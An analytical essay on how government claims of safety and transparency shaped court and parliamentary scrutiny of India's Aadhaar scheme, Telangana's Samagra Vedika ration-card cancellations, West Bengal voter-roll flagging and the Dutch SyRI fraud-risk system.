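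The government introduced the Aadhaar Bill as a money bill in March 2016, apparently because it had a majority in the lower house but not in the upper one, according to Udayavani's *SC to constitute seven-judge bench to consider issue relating to Money Bill* (2023). The upper house returned the bill with five proposed amendments. These would have let people leave the scheme, allowed other ways for people to identify themselves, banned uses beyond government benefits, narrowed the national security exception, and added an outside official to the committee that would review disclosures under that exception. The lower house rejected all five the same day.

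Jairam Ramesh, a member of the upper house, challenged the Aadhaar Act's classification as a money bill in the Supreme Court. In May 2016 the Attorney General argued that the court couldn't review the Speaker's certificate, according to Legally India's *SC hears the Aadhaar #NotAMoneyBill Challenge*. Surendranath pointed out in *Aadhaar Act as a Money Bill* that if this was right, it wouldn't matter whether the bill met the conditions in Article 110.

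The government also defended the classification on its merits. It argued that judges should look at a bill's main purpose, and that this bill's main purpose was in section 7, which lets the government require Aadhaar from people who claim benefits paid out of the Consolidated Fund. Section 57 covered other uses, including by private companies, but the government described it as incidental, and even as a limit on companies because it required them to obtain consent.

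The Supreme Court of India ruled in September 2018 in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, a case named after the retired judge who had challenged the scheme in 2012. Justice A.K. Sikri wrote for three of the five judges. They agreed that the importance of the upper house called for a strict reading of Article 110, and they rejected the argument that courts could never review the Speaker's decision. But they found that the bill was a money bill. The petitioners had accepted that section 7 was the main provision and had the elements of a money bill, and the majority treated the other disputed clauses as incidental to it. They said that section 57 merely permitted other uses and that they had struck part of it down anyway. Justice Ashok Bhushan also accepted the classification in a separate opinion, as Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act* explains.

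The point about striking down part of section 57 is weak, because Article 110 concerns what a bill contains when Parliament votes on it, and in 2016 the Aadhaar bill contained the clause on private companies. The majority also took evidence of the act's main purpose from its introduction and statement of objects, which the government had written. The petitioners' concession makes this less serious, but if judges classify a bill partly by how its drafters describe it, a government can avoid the upper house by describing a bill carefully.

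Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, the only dissenter, read the word "only" in its ordinary sense. He held that a bill allowing private companies to use the number couldn't qualify as a money bill, called its passage as one "a fraud on the Constitution" and would have struck down the whole act on that ground.

Other judges later shared part of his concern. In November 2019 a five-judge bench in *Rojer Mathew*, a case about tribunals, found that the 2018 majority hadn't properly explained the effect of "only", and it referred the question to seven judges. In January 2021 the court still voted four to one against reviewing the Aadhaar judgment. Chandrachud (2021) dissented again. He wanted to wait for the larger bench because it might reject the 2018 majority's reasoning.

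Chief Justice Chandrachud promised in October 2023 to form the bench of seven, but he retired a year later with the question undecided. In August 2025 a government lawyer told the court that the matter was still before seven judges, according to LiveLaw's *ASG* (2025), and the court doesn't appear to have ruled since. The government has kept using money bills. Patel and Luthra, in *Money bill or constitutional shortcut*, criticise its use of one in 2026 to raise the number of Supreme Court judges, not counting the Chief Justice, from 33 to 37.

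### The presentation to the judges

Ajay Bhushan Pandey, the authority's chief executive, spoke to the court on 22 and 27 March 2018. He said a supercomputer would need longer than the age of the universe to break the 2048-bit encryption key protecting the data, according to NDTV's *Will Take Supercomputer "Age Of Universe" To Hack Into Data* (2018).

*Universe's strength needed to break Aadhaar encryption* (Jain, 2018) reports that the judges asked Pandey about much more than encryption, including people whose fingerprints failed and the storage of logs. Chandrachud asked whether an enrolment operator could copy data before encrypting it. According to SFLC.in's *Updates on Aadhaar Final Hearing*, Pandey replied that the authority's own software collected the biometrics and that it was an offence for an operator to keep data. Sikri asked what an organisation kept after checking someone's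 identity. Pandey said that it kept the transaction details but not the biometrics, and that the authority or its appointee audited such organisations, according to Governance Now's *Authentication agencies keep Aadhaar transaction details minus biometrics* (2018).

One slide showed that the success rate of biometric checks for government services had fallen from 96.4% in 2013 to 88% in 2018, as The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time* reported at the time. The petitioners put questions to Pandey and received answers, but nobody cross-examined him as a witness, and the court didn't appoint its own technical expert.

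Business Standard's *SC considers UIDAI PowerPoint presentation in holding Aadhaar scheme safe* describes the majority's reliance on the slides as extensive, and the judgment supports this. The majority cited slides 14, 28 and 29 for the security of identity checks and slides 30 and 31 for the authority's defences. They called the encryption "almost foolproof". After reviewing the structure "as demonstrated by the respondents in the powerpoint presentation", along with the act and the authority's data protection arrangements, they concluded that it would be very difficult to build a profile of anyone from the central database.

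Besides the slides, the majority relied on the act, which forbids the authority from recording why someone's identity was checked, bans the sharing of fingerprints and iris scans, and makes many abuses criminal offences. They also recorded the assurance of the government's lawyers that no state would want to put 1.2 billion people under surveillance, and called it a responsible statement. But they added that they had not deliberated on that argument, so it would be unfair to say that they simply took the government's word on that point.

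### Why the majority upheld the scheme

In 2017 nine judges of the same court had recognised privacy as a fundamental right and held that any restriction on it needed a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect. The 2018 majority found that Aadhaar met these conditions. Welfare schemes cost about 3% of GDP, and studies had found that grain often failed to reach its intended recipients because officials couldn't identify them. Many poor people had no other proof of identity. Aadhaar collected little data compared with what people routinely give to employers, schools and phone companies.

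The majority also noted that the same person often held both of the rights at stake. A labourer loses some privacy by giving fingerprints but may gain food, work and a recognised identity. The judges acknowledged that enrolment was voluntary in form but "virtually becomes compulsory" for anyone who needs a benefit, and they upheld the scheme on that basis.

The majority's treatment of people wrongly refused is less convincing. The authority claimed biometric accuracy of 99.76%, and the majority reasoned that scrapping Aadhaar would hurt the 99.76% of beneficiaries it worked for in order to protect the rest. Pandey's slide gave a failure rate of 12% for government services. The two figures probably measure different things, since someone who fails once may succeed on a second try or show another document. But the failure rate at the point of service is better evidence of whether people get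 their grain. The finance ministry's *Economic Survey* for 2016–17 had reported estimated failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan.

Bhushan answered more convincingly that officials had also turned away many eligible people before Aadhaar and that no evidence showed an increase. He added that a failed scan didn't entitle anyone to refuse a benefit under section 7, and he pointed to a government circular of October 2017 on how to serve people whose scans failed. The circular protects claimants if shopkeepers follow it, but the court had little evidence about how many did.

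### The dissent on surveillance

Chandrachud thought the majority had focused too narrowly on the central database when it looked for a surveillance system. That database might hold little about anyone, but once banks, phone companies and welfare offices all filed their records under the same number, someone could join those records into a profile.

He also drew on a March 2018 report by Manindra Agrawal, a computer scientist who sat on the authority's own review bodies. Agrawal thought the system broadly secure but warned that anyone who obtained the log of identity checks could learn where a person had been at each check over the previous five years. The majority had cited the existence of these review bodies as a safeguard. They also cut the period for which the authority could keep the log from five years to six months, which considerably reduced the risk Agrawal described.

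Two more of Chandrachud's objections concern verifiability. A foreign company owned the source code of the de-duplication software, and the authority only had a licence to use it. No independent regulator oversaw the authority, which ran the system, set its rules and decided whether to prosecute breaches. He also found section 7 too broad because the government could extend it to almost any dealing with a citizen. BloombergQuint reported that he would have ordered phone companies to delete the data they had collected through Aadhaar.

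### What the auditors found

The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Audit Report on 'Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India' Presented* (2022) covers 2014–15 to 2018–19, a period that includes the months of the hearing. Parliament received the report in April 2022, more than eleven years after the first Aadhaar number was issued. According to The Wire, it was the auditor's first performance audit of the authority.

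The majority had written that there was "no possibility of obtaining duplicate card", but the auditors found that the authority had issued numbers to different residents with the same biometric data and had to cancel close to half a million such records (Rediff, 2022). This is about one number in 2,500, a low error rate for such a large database, and Rediff notes that standards had since improved. However, the majority used the claim that duplicates were impossible to explain why Aadhaar was better than other identity documents, and no one had independently tested that claim for them.

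The auditors also criticised the authority for charging people to update biometrics that it had captured badly, and for issuing numbers to children under five based on their parents' details. According to Moneylife's *Aadhaar Database Continues To Have Faulty Biometrics, Unpaired Documents*, the authority had not matched all its numbers with the holders' identity papers, which made the database less reliable.

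Two other findings matter more to the dispute about safety. The authority had not made sure that the applications its partner organisations used could not store residents' personal information. The majority had relied on rules forbidding those organisations to store biometrics, and the auditors were pointing out that someone has to check compliance with such rules. The authority also had no system for analysing why identity checks failed, so it could give the court a failure rate but would have struggled to say how many failures the equipment caused.

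### What Parliament and the government restored

The majority struck down the part of section 57 that let companies use Aadhaar under a contract, because a contract isn't a law and companies could exploit people's biometrics commercially. They quashed the rules that made people link Aadhaar to bank accounts and phone numbers. They said schools couldn't demand Aadhaar for admission, and they ordered officials not to deny benefits to children who lacked a number.

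Parliament responded with an amending act in July 2019, after a temporary ordinance in March. The government passed the act as an ordinary bill, so the upper house had a full vote on private use for the first time.

| Issue | What the majority decided in 2018 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Struck down use under a contract | The 2019 act deleted section 57 but lets the government approve uses by rule; since 2025 companies can apply |
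| Bank accounts and phones | Quashed compulsory linking | The 2019 act lets customers choose Aadhaar as proof of identity |
| Records of identity checks | Limited retention to six months and barred metadata | The 2019 act did not reverse this |
| Disclosure for national security | Required a more senior official, preferably with a judicial officer | The 2019 act requires a more senior official but no judge |
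| Disclosure by court order | Gave the person a right to be heard | The 2019 act adopted this and requires a High Court judge |
| Criminal complaints | Recommended that victims be able to complain, not just the authority | The 2019 act allows it |
| Leaving the scheme | Allowed children to leave at 18, and people enrolled before the 2016 act to leave if they refused consent | The 2019 act gives children six months to leave after turning 18 and says nothing about adults |

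Parliament did as much on complaints as the court had asked. The government can say that it also did what the majority required on private use, since the majority had objected to the lack of a law and Parliament then passed one. People must consent, and a company that uses Aadhaar for identity checks must tell them about the alternatives. This answers the objection about contracts, but it doesn't fully answer the one about commercial exploitation, because consent given at a shop counter or in an app may not be much of a choice.

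Rules made in 2020 let public bodies apply to use Aadhaar for purposes such as "good governance", and an amendment in January 2025 extended this to private entities. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) names e-commerce, travel, tourism, hospitality and health among the sectors that would benefit. A company needs government approval for its particular purpose, as the lawyers' summary in Mondaq explains, so companies have not regained the freedom to use Aadhaar under any contract. But officials now decide which commercial uses serve the public, and Parliament doesn't vote on each one.

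In 2016 the upper house proposed confining Aadhaar to government benefits. The Supreme Court majority went part of the way in 2018 by striking down its use under contract, but the government has since moved to widen its use. Roy reports in *Supreme Court seeks Centre, ECI response on plea* that in June 2026 the Court asked the central and state governments and the Election Commission to respond to a petition that would restrict Aadhaar to proof of identity and bar its use to prove citizenship, address or age.

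### Jamaica and Kenya

In April 2019 three judges of Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down the whole of a 2017 law that required everyone to enrol in a biometric identity system and made refusal a crime. Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, had brought the challenge. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes discussed the Aadhaar opinions at length and preferred Chandrachud's dissent, which he found more sensitive to privacy and freedom than the majority opinion. The Jamaican law was harsher than the Indian one because it punished people who didn't enrol, so the judges might have struck it down even if they had followed the Indian majority. In 2021 Jamaica's parliament passed a replacement that made enrolment voluntary.

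Kenya's High Court took a middle course in January 2020. The government had created a national identity database, known as Huduma Namba, through a few lines in a bill that amended many unrelated laws. Three judges heard expert witnesses from both sides under cross-examination and considered the Indian and Jamaican decisions. They accepted, as the Indian majority had, that the state had a legitimate interest in such a database. But they barred the collection of DNA and precise home locations, and held that the project could proceed only after the government had put a comprehensive regulatory framework in place. In October 2021 another judge found that the government had begun issuing cards without the required assessment of the risks to people's data, and ordered it to carry one out.

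Kenya's approach seems the better way for courts to handle a claim that a system is safe. The judges made the safeguards a condition of going ahead, without assuming that the database would be abused or accepting the government's description as proof that it wouldn't be. However, the government's conduct in 2021 suggests that someone still has to enforce such a condition.

### Did the claim of safety weaken the court's scrutiny?

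The claim was made directly to the court, in detail and under questioning. It was largely accurate if "safe" meant that hackers couldn't read the biometrics in the central database. Other data was less secure. In January 2018 *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, had reported paying 500 rupees for a login that revealed the names, addresses and photographs of Aadhaar holders, and the authority replied that the biometric data was secure. Pandey's own slide showed a serious problem with errors. The hardest question was whether operators, partner organisations or officials might abuse the system, and on this the court depended largely on rules and on the account of the body it was reviewing.

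The presentation answered the petitioners' case, but outsiders could not verify it. The majority gave it as a reason for finding that Aadhaar didn't enable surveillance, which is the strongest kind of evidence that a claim affected oversight. Before ruling, the judges could have asked an independent expert to inspect the database and the partner organisations' software. The auditors examined the authority's supervision of those organisations over the same period and found it inadequate. The claim of safety probably did deflect the court's scrutiny on this point.

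There are good reasons not to make a stronger claim about the presentation's influence. Judges often defer to the state on technical matters, and the majority thought the petitioners had shown only a possibility of surveillance. That view of the burden of proof might have led to the same result without the presentation. Chandrachud heard the same presentation and wasn't persuaded, so it can't explain the outcome by itself. The majority also ordered less data retention, less private use and tighter rules on disclosure, which it would hardly have done if it had thought the system safe in every sense.

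The word "voluntary" had less effect. The majority saw that people who needed rations had no real choice, and even used the word in people's favour by saying that those enrolled before 2016 could leave, though Parliament then failed to provide for this. "Money bill" is a legal category rather than a virtue label, but it restricted oversight more than any of those labels did. The upper house had examined the bill closely and identified several faults, but the classification left the lower house free to ignore its findings.

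According to Digital India's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025), the 2025 rules would help improve "transparency and inclusivity in the decision-making process". The rules let more companies check people's identities, which doesn't obviously make any decision more transparent. But the claim appeared in a public notice, and there is no sign so far that a court or parliamentary committee has relied on it.

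## Telangana's household profiling and the ration cards it cancelled

Aadhaar can confirm who someone is, but not whether they are poor enough to qualify for subsidised grain. Several Indian states have adopted other software to check eligibility, and Telangana, a southern state of more than 30 million people, presents itself as the pioneer. Its system, Samagra Vedika, draws on as many as 30 government databases to build a profile of each resident. Officials consult the profile before granting or refusing a benefit.

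The Hyderabad police were the first to use the profiling system, in 2016, to profile people of interest. The state tried it in the food programme the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera.

The reporters' main case is Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living. The state cancelled her family's food card in 2016. She applied for a new one, waited more than four years, and in 2021 learned that officials had refused it on the grounds that her husband owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw, and the car belonged to a man called Syed Hyder Ali.

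### How the software turns many records into one person

Entity resolution means deciding which records in separate databases refer to the same person. This is hard in Telangana because the databases don't all use the same identity number. The fields they share are mostly names and addresses, which clerks spell in many ways, so a program that accepted only exact matches would miss most of the links.

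Amnesty International (2024) explains how such software usually works. It couldn't see Telangana's design, but a presentation the state gave to the World Bank suggests that the system compares names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. The state had more than 380 million records, and comparing every pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons, so the software first cleans the data and sorts it into blocks of records that look roughly alike. It then scores the similarity of each pair within a block, counts any pair above a set threshold as a match, and treats each group of matching records as one person.

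In an invented example, a rickshaw puller has a ration record, and a man on a nearby street has registered a car.

| Field (maximum points) | Ration record | Vehicle record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name (40) | Abdul Karim | Abdul Kareem Khan | 32 |
| Address (30) | 12-2-41 Asif Nagar | 12-2-417 Asifnagar | 27 |
| Father's name (20) | Abdul Rahim | (blank) | 10 |
| Date of birth (10) | 1 January 1955 | 1 January 1956 | 8 |
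| Total (100) | | | 77 |

If the threshold is 75, the software treats the two men as one. Telangana's rules deny a food card to any family with a four-wheeler, so the system marks the rickshaw puller's household as ineligible. The match earned half the points for the father's name even though that field was blank, because a designer chose to treat missing information as neutral. If the vehicle record also resembles a shop's tax record, the grouping stage may combine all three and treat the rickshaw puller as a shopkeeper too.

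Raising the threshold to 80 would clear this household, but it would also clear a genuine car owner with a misspelled registration and a score of 78. Aadhaar's fingerprint checks involve the same trade-off. Amnesty International argues that a government that has paid for such a system has a reason to prefer finding too much fraud to finding too little.

A system can also be accurate overall and still be wrong about a large share of the households it flags. Suppose a million households hold food cards and 20,000 of them own cars. The software flags all 20,000 but also wrongly links a car to 1% of the others, another 9,800 households. An official could truthfully say the software was right about 99% of households, although about a third of those it flagged had no car.

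### What the state said and what it released

*Data "Of the People, By the People, For the People"*, a chapter of the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual report to Parliament, argued in 2019 for linking databases. It used the example of a car owner who wrongly receives benefits for the poor. It said that if the vehicle registry and the food programme shared data, the government could stop his benefits, and could correct wrongful exclusions "in the same way". The survey also praised Samagra Vedika as a sign of what such integration could achieve, as the Deccan Chronicle reported in *Economic Survey praises Telangana for citizens' data bank*. The survey did not consider that linking the two databases could wrongly identify a rickshaw puller as a car owner.

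Telangana's government called the technology "high precision" and said "it never misses the right match". Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, told Al Jazeera that Samagra Vedika had replaced an opaque system, in which officials often abused their discretion, with a "transparent and accountable" one. He added that the state had bought it through an open tender, and that departments had tested it on samples and found it very accurate.

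Outsiders can see from an open tender how the state chose a supplier, but not how the product works. The IT department refused the reporters' request for the source code and data formats, saying that the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had "rights over" them. The right to information law lets officials withhold trade secrets and intellectual property if release would harm a company's competitive position, unless the larger public interest justifies disclosure. Amnesty International notes that the department never weighed that interest.

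The reporters' requests in several states produced the criteria for excluding people, the names of the databases, the procedures for using the software's results, and some local lists of people who had lost benefits (Tapasya, 2024, *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part II)*). No office supplied evidence of the software's accuracy. *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)* (Shrivastava, 2024) says that the team eventually worked out error figures from papers that governments had filed in courts and a state assembly.

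Telangana officials also offered Tapasya a demonstration. According to The Reporters' Collective, three of them rushed through a slide show in a conference room and didn't let her record it or take a copy.

Amnesty International tried to test the state's system indirectly. The system is built on EntityMatch, a general matching product sold by Posidex. The researchers planned to enter records of invented people and see which ones EntityMatch merged, but they gave up after a year because access cost too much. They also observed that nearly all successful outside audits of government algorithms have involved software that the public body built or legally owned.

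### Cards cancelled without a check

Under the state's instructions, officials still had to verify applicants in person, and they could overrule the software. But they had to supply reasons and evidence only if they disagreed with its result. Officials in the three states where Tapasya reported said they didn't cross-check before stopping a benefit and looked into a case only if someone complained.

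Many families learned of a cancellation only when they tried to collect their food. The Caravan, an Indian magazine, described a Hyderabad family of six who tried repeatedly to draw rations in 2019 until the dealer told them that their card, issued in 2006, no longer existed. Bismillah Bee traced the real owner of a car wrongly attributed to the family and took the proof to the authorities. They admitted the mistake but refused her again, this time because the family's income was supposedly too high, which the reporters found was untrue.

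Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Samagra Vedika was not responsible for all of these decisions. The count begins two years before the state used the software for food cards, and The Caravan reports that a government affidavit linked the cancellations to the removal of duplicates through Aadhaar. Parasa (2024), checking a viral rumour, traced 95,040 cancellations in one district to 2016, when Samagra Vedika was only a pilot in the food programme. The software's share of the total is unknown, partly because the state gave most families no reason for its decision.

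### What the Supreme Court ordered in 2022

S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, filed a public interest case. The Telangana High Court dismissed it in March 2021 because the government had lifted the pandemic lockdown, and Masood appealed.

On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), Supreme Court of India judges L. Nageswara Rao and B.R. Gavai called the dismissal "cryptic". They ordered the state to send officials into the field to verify every card it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016, and to consider complaints from cardholders without undue delay. They also ordered the state's most senior civil servant to swear an affidavit describing any field checks made before the cancellations and what the state had done since.

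The judges told the state's lawyer, "You cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, 2022). According to The News Minute, they noted that the state had applied 17 parameters before cancelling cards and asked how it had applied them. The petitioner and other press reports put the number of cancelled cards at 1.9 million, while Deccan Herald gave 2.1 million in its report of the same hearing.

The order did not require the state to release the code, the threshold or any test results. That made sense for the people in the case, because a home visit can show whether a household has a car more quickly than an expert can review a matching program. But the order left the software in place for the next round of applications.

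### How often was the state wrong?

By July 2022, 491,899 people had applied for verification. Officials had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471. These were the latest public figures when the investigation appeared.

15,471 ÷ 205,734 = 7.5%

The investigation concluded that "at least" 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected. The count of 15,471 families is a fair minimum, since the state approved each of them despite having a strong incentive to refuse. The percentage is less certain because only about a quarter of the households that lost cards applied, and people who knew they were ineligible had less reason to do so. The error rate among all the cancelled cards could therefore be lower than 7.5%. It would be 0.8% if the families already approved were the only ones wrongly rejected.

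The re-check may also have undercounted wrongful cancellations. Some eligible families would have moved, never heard about it, or given up after years of refusals. The department that had cancelled the cards also decided the appeals, and Bismillah Bee's experience suggests that proving the software wrong wasn't always enough. Some families that were poor in 2016 might have earned slightly too much to qualify by 2022. If the same share of all applicants had succeeded, about 37,000 families would have got their cards back. If the rate held for all 1.9 million cards, the figure would be about 143,000, but that is a guess. Independent visits to a random sample of the families who lost cards would have given a much better estimate.

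The state estimated that the software linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5% of cases, and that most of these errors had been corrected. This contradicts the re-check's figure less directly than the investigation implies, because the state counted faulty links, while the re-check's figure was for families who got a card back, whatever the original reason for losing it.

### The argument from fraud

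The government at first said that all the cancelled cards belonged to fraudulent claimants and that cancelling them had saved large sums. Posidex advertises savings of "a few hundred crores" (several billion rupees) a year for a state. Neither has published data that would let anyone check these claims.

The argument has some merit. Corrupt officials and ineligible claimants have long diverted Indian food subsidies, and a paper system that relied on a local official's word gave poor families little protection from bribery. Even in the re-check, officials rejected more than nine in ten of the applications they decided. Some of those refusals may have been wrong, but probably not most of them.

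Every cancelled card looks like a saving in the accounts, whether or not the family was entitled to it. Profiling households also does nothing about theft further up the supply chain. Maher Bee, whose family also lost out because of a car it didn't own, told the reporters that she was buying the scheme's rice at more than three times the price from dealers who had siphoned it off.

In early 2024 Ranjan defended the system again, in the South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. He said that it now filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, up from 84%, and that Al Jazeera had found "a single case" of a genuine applicant wrongly excluded. The 95% figure does not show how many honest applicants the software rejects. Al Jazeera's reporters had visited and confirmed three such cases, the petition listed about ten, and in November 2023 the High Court had found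 two women eligible. The two women still had to wait until the state next issued cards.

Telangana reopened applications on a large scale in 2025 and received 2.8 million between January and July, according to NewsMeter's *28 lakh new ration card applications filed this year*. UNI (2025) reported that in May the minister promised that officials would verify cards in a "transparent and accountable manner" and exclude no genuine beneficiary. Officials were to visit homes "wherever necessary". By July 2026 the state had 10.5 million cards covering 34 million people, and told all of them to complete an electronic identity check to keep receiving food, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*.

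### Voters with "logical discrepancies"

In 2026 the Supreme Court faced a similar problem on a larger scale. The Election Commission, a constitutional body that runs India's elections, was checking its voter rolls through an exercise called the Special Intensive Revision. In West Bengal, its software tried to link each voter to the 2002 roll, often through a parent. According to The Pioneer's *SC directs EC to display names on logical discrepancies list in WB*, the software flagged a "logical discrepancy" if, for example, the parent's name didn't match or the parent appeared to be less than 15 or more than 50 years older than the voter.

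The court put the number of voters flagged at 12.5 million, while SCC Online's *West Bengal SIR* gives 13.6 million. The Reporters' Collective found that the software was untested and that the commission had deployed it without written protocols. The software flagged 17% of voters in West Bengal and 41% in Madhya Pradesh. Most of the 2002 records were in Bengali, and computers had translated them into English, which can easily make the same father's name differ between records.

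On 19 January 2026 three judges, led by Chief Justice Surya Kant, said the process should be transparent. They ordered the commission to display the names of flagged voters at village council and block offices, where people could also hand in documents and objections, according to Rediff's *SC directs public display of voter discrepancies in Bengal* (2026). Those who hadn't yet responded had ten days, according to Business Today's *Supreme Court directs ECI to show list of voters flagged* (2026), and the state government had to supply staff.

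A month later, in its order of 20 February, the Supreme Court of India (2026) described a "trust deficit" between the state government and the commission. It asked the Calcutta High Court to release serving and former judicial officers to rule on the outstanding cases (Supreme Court Observer, *SC turns to Calcutta HC for adjudication of LD claims*). About five million cases remained, so the Supreme Court soon enlarged the pool of officers and specified which documents counted, according to Verdictum, a legal news site.

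*Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports that the commission told a hearing on 13 April that the judicial officers had rejected 47% of the cases. If that means they rejected the voters, slightly more than half of the people whose cases were decided had a right to vote that the software had put in doubt. The figure isn't comparable with Telangana's 7.5%, since the tests and the people were different, but these decisions at least came from outside the body that had raised the doubts. Justice Joymalya Bagchi was still troubled that voters had no adequate appeal and said that they were being "sandwiched" between authorities, according to *Supreme Court questions ECI's SIR framework, flags inconsistencies in Bengal voter revision* (The Week, 2026).

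### Did the labels weaken oversight?

Telangana made its boldest claims to journalists and, in its slides, to the World Bank. The finance ministry gave Parliament a favourable account. There is no sign that the state asked the Supreme Court to rely on the software's transparency or precision.

The system was "transparent" only in that a persistent person could learn the criteria and the names of the databases. A family that had lost its rations couldn't find out which record had led to the cancellation, let alone check the match. Ranjan could fairly say that the old system was opaque too. The claim that the new system "never misses the right match" may even be true, since a low enough threshold will flag every real car owner along with a great many other people.

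When the reporters asked for the code, the department refused, citing the supplier's rights. It would presumably have refused even if nobody had called the system transparent, so secrecy explains the refusal better than the label does. Tapasya did get a slide show in place of records she had a legal right to request, but she was a journalist rather than an overseer, and it didn't reassure her.

The High Court dismissed the case because the lockdown had ended, and the Supreme Court ordered a re-check of every card. Neither court gave the label as a reason, so the evidence doesn't show that the label deflected oversight in Telangana. Most of the damage came from cancelling cards without notice, which kept cases from reaching any oversight body for years.

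The voter roll case comes closer to showing that an official assurance affected a court. The Reporters' Collective found that central software had generated the notices en masse, contrary to what the commission told the Supreme Court, and that local officers had to sign tens of thousands within two weeks. An assurance that officers were exercising their own judgment would matter to a court deciding how much protection voters needed. But the judges ordered publication in January and brought in judicial officers in February, so any influence the assurance had was brief. The commission was also candid when that helped its case, telling the same court that its earlier software for finding duplicate voters had worked so badly that it stopped using it after 2023. Its own manual had ordered officials to run that software on the entire roll that year.

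## The Netherlands: the SyRI fraud-risk system and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

India's Supreme Court ordered home visits in Telangana but left the matching software in use. Two years earlier, on 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court had gone further by striking down the legislation behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), which the Dutch government used to link people's records and pick out likely cases of benefit and tax fraud. The judges never saw the risk model, and the State lost mainly because nobody outside the government could check it.

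Meanwhile, Amsterdam was developing Smart Check, an algorithm to choose which welfare applications officials should investigate. Its designers tested it for bias, consulted welfare recipients and gave journalists the code. The city still dropped Smart Check in November 2023 because it could not rule out that the algorithm discriminated.

### How SyRI picked people out

SyRI grew out of joint inspection teams that Dutch tax, benefit and other officials had organised since 2003. A project called Waterproof, which began in 2005, used water consumption data to check the living situation of social assistance claimants in 65 municipalities. The data protection authority criticised it, and investigators then set up a closed environment for linking files and building risk profiles. The environment became known as the "black box" and ran until 2010.

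Under the later system, according to The Hague District Court (2020), two or more public bodies would agree on a project and ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI. Municipalities, the two national benefit agencies, the tax administration, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could take part. They could use 17 categories of data, including tax, work, housing, debts, pensions, education, fines and whether a person had health insurance.

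1. The participants sent their files to a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and kept a key.
2. Software compared the coded records with a risk model. Each indicator of possible fraud earned points, with more points for rarer circumstances, and anyone who reached a fixed cut-off became a "potential hit".
3. The foundation used the key to restore the names of the hits and passed their data to the ministry.
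4. Analysts at the labour inspectorate studied these records, removed false hits and decided whom to report.
5. The minister sent a risk report on each person to the bodies that needed it. Police and prosecutors could ask for it too, and it could stay on a register for two years.

The government gave parliament a few examples of indicators, including a person with several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood who registers several vehicles within a short time. In an invented case where the garages earn 40 points, the vehicles 35, and the cut-off is 70, a benefit claimant with both would become a hit, but one with only the garages would not. An honest claimant who stores furniture for relatives and repairs old cars would score the same 75 points as a dealer with undeclared income.

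That claimant would probably never find out. The minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette, but nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a report on them existed. They could ask to see the register, but they had to do so on their own initiative.

Between 2008 and 2014, 22 joint inspection projects used SyRI or its forerunners. Of the 21 that had finished, 19 targeted particular neighbourhoods. Five more projects started after the new legislation took effect, including projects in two parts of Rotterdam, in Capelle aan den IJssel and in the Schalkwijk district of Haarlem. The minister said the neighbourhood projects were meant to improve living conditions and offered care to people who avoided it.

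### What parliament approved

Both houses of parliament passed the SyRI bill in 2013, with no votes against and hardly any debate. In its explanation of the bill, the government described the system as a way to link and analyse data "anonymously in a secure environment". The act took effect on 1 January 2014.

Members of parliament voted on the act before they could see the list of 17 data categories, because the act left the list to a decree, which the government issued in September 2014. The Council of State, whose advisory division reviews bills and decrees, criticised the list that year. It said it was hard to think of any personal data the list would exclude, and that the drafters seemed to want "the widest possible reach". The data protection authority also objected. The government kept a broad list, which didn't need another vote because it was in a decree.

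In a later opinion on digitisation, the Council of State said SyRI's approach was in line with self-learning systems. A junior minister replied to parliament that SyRI was not self-learning and did not predict whether anyone would commit an offence. He said it compared existing facts, and that an official had to look into any discrepancy before taking a decision with legal consequences.

### The judgment of February 2020

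Five organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the campaign group Privacy First, brought the case with two authors, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. The court ruled that one of the five, a national council of benefit clients, couldn't sue because it wasn't a legal entity. It also ruled that the two authors couldn't sue, because they hadn't shown a concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. Few people could have shown one, because the law required officials to tell them so little.

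The claim rested mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as the country's economic well-being. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about whether the interference was justified.

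The court first tried to establish what SyRI was. The claimants called it a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning whose results are hard to explain. The State called it a "simple decision tree". The judges said they couldn't tell whether the State was right, because it had not disclosed the model or any other information they could verify objectively. They still accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, because ministers had told parliament so, but the law they were reviewing would have allowed it.

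The court then accepted several of the State's arguments. It agreed that fraud was serious, citing undisputed estimates of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between half a billion and one billion euros in welfare fraud. It said the government should use new technology against fraud. The claimants had argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing, but the court held that the State didn't have to prove in advance that the system worked.

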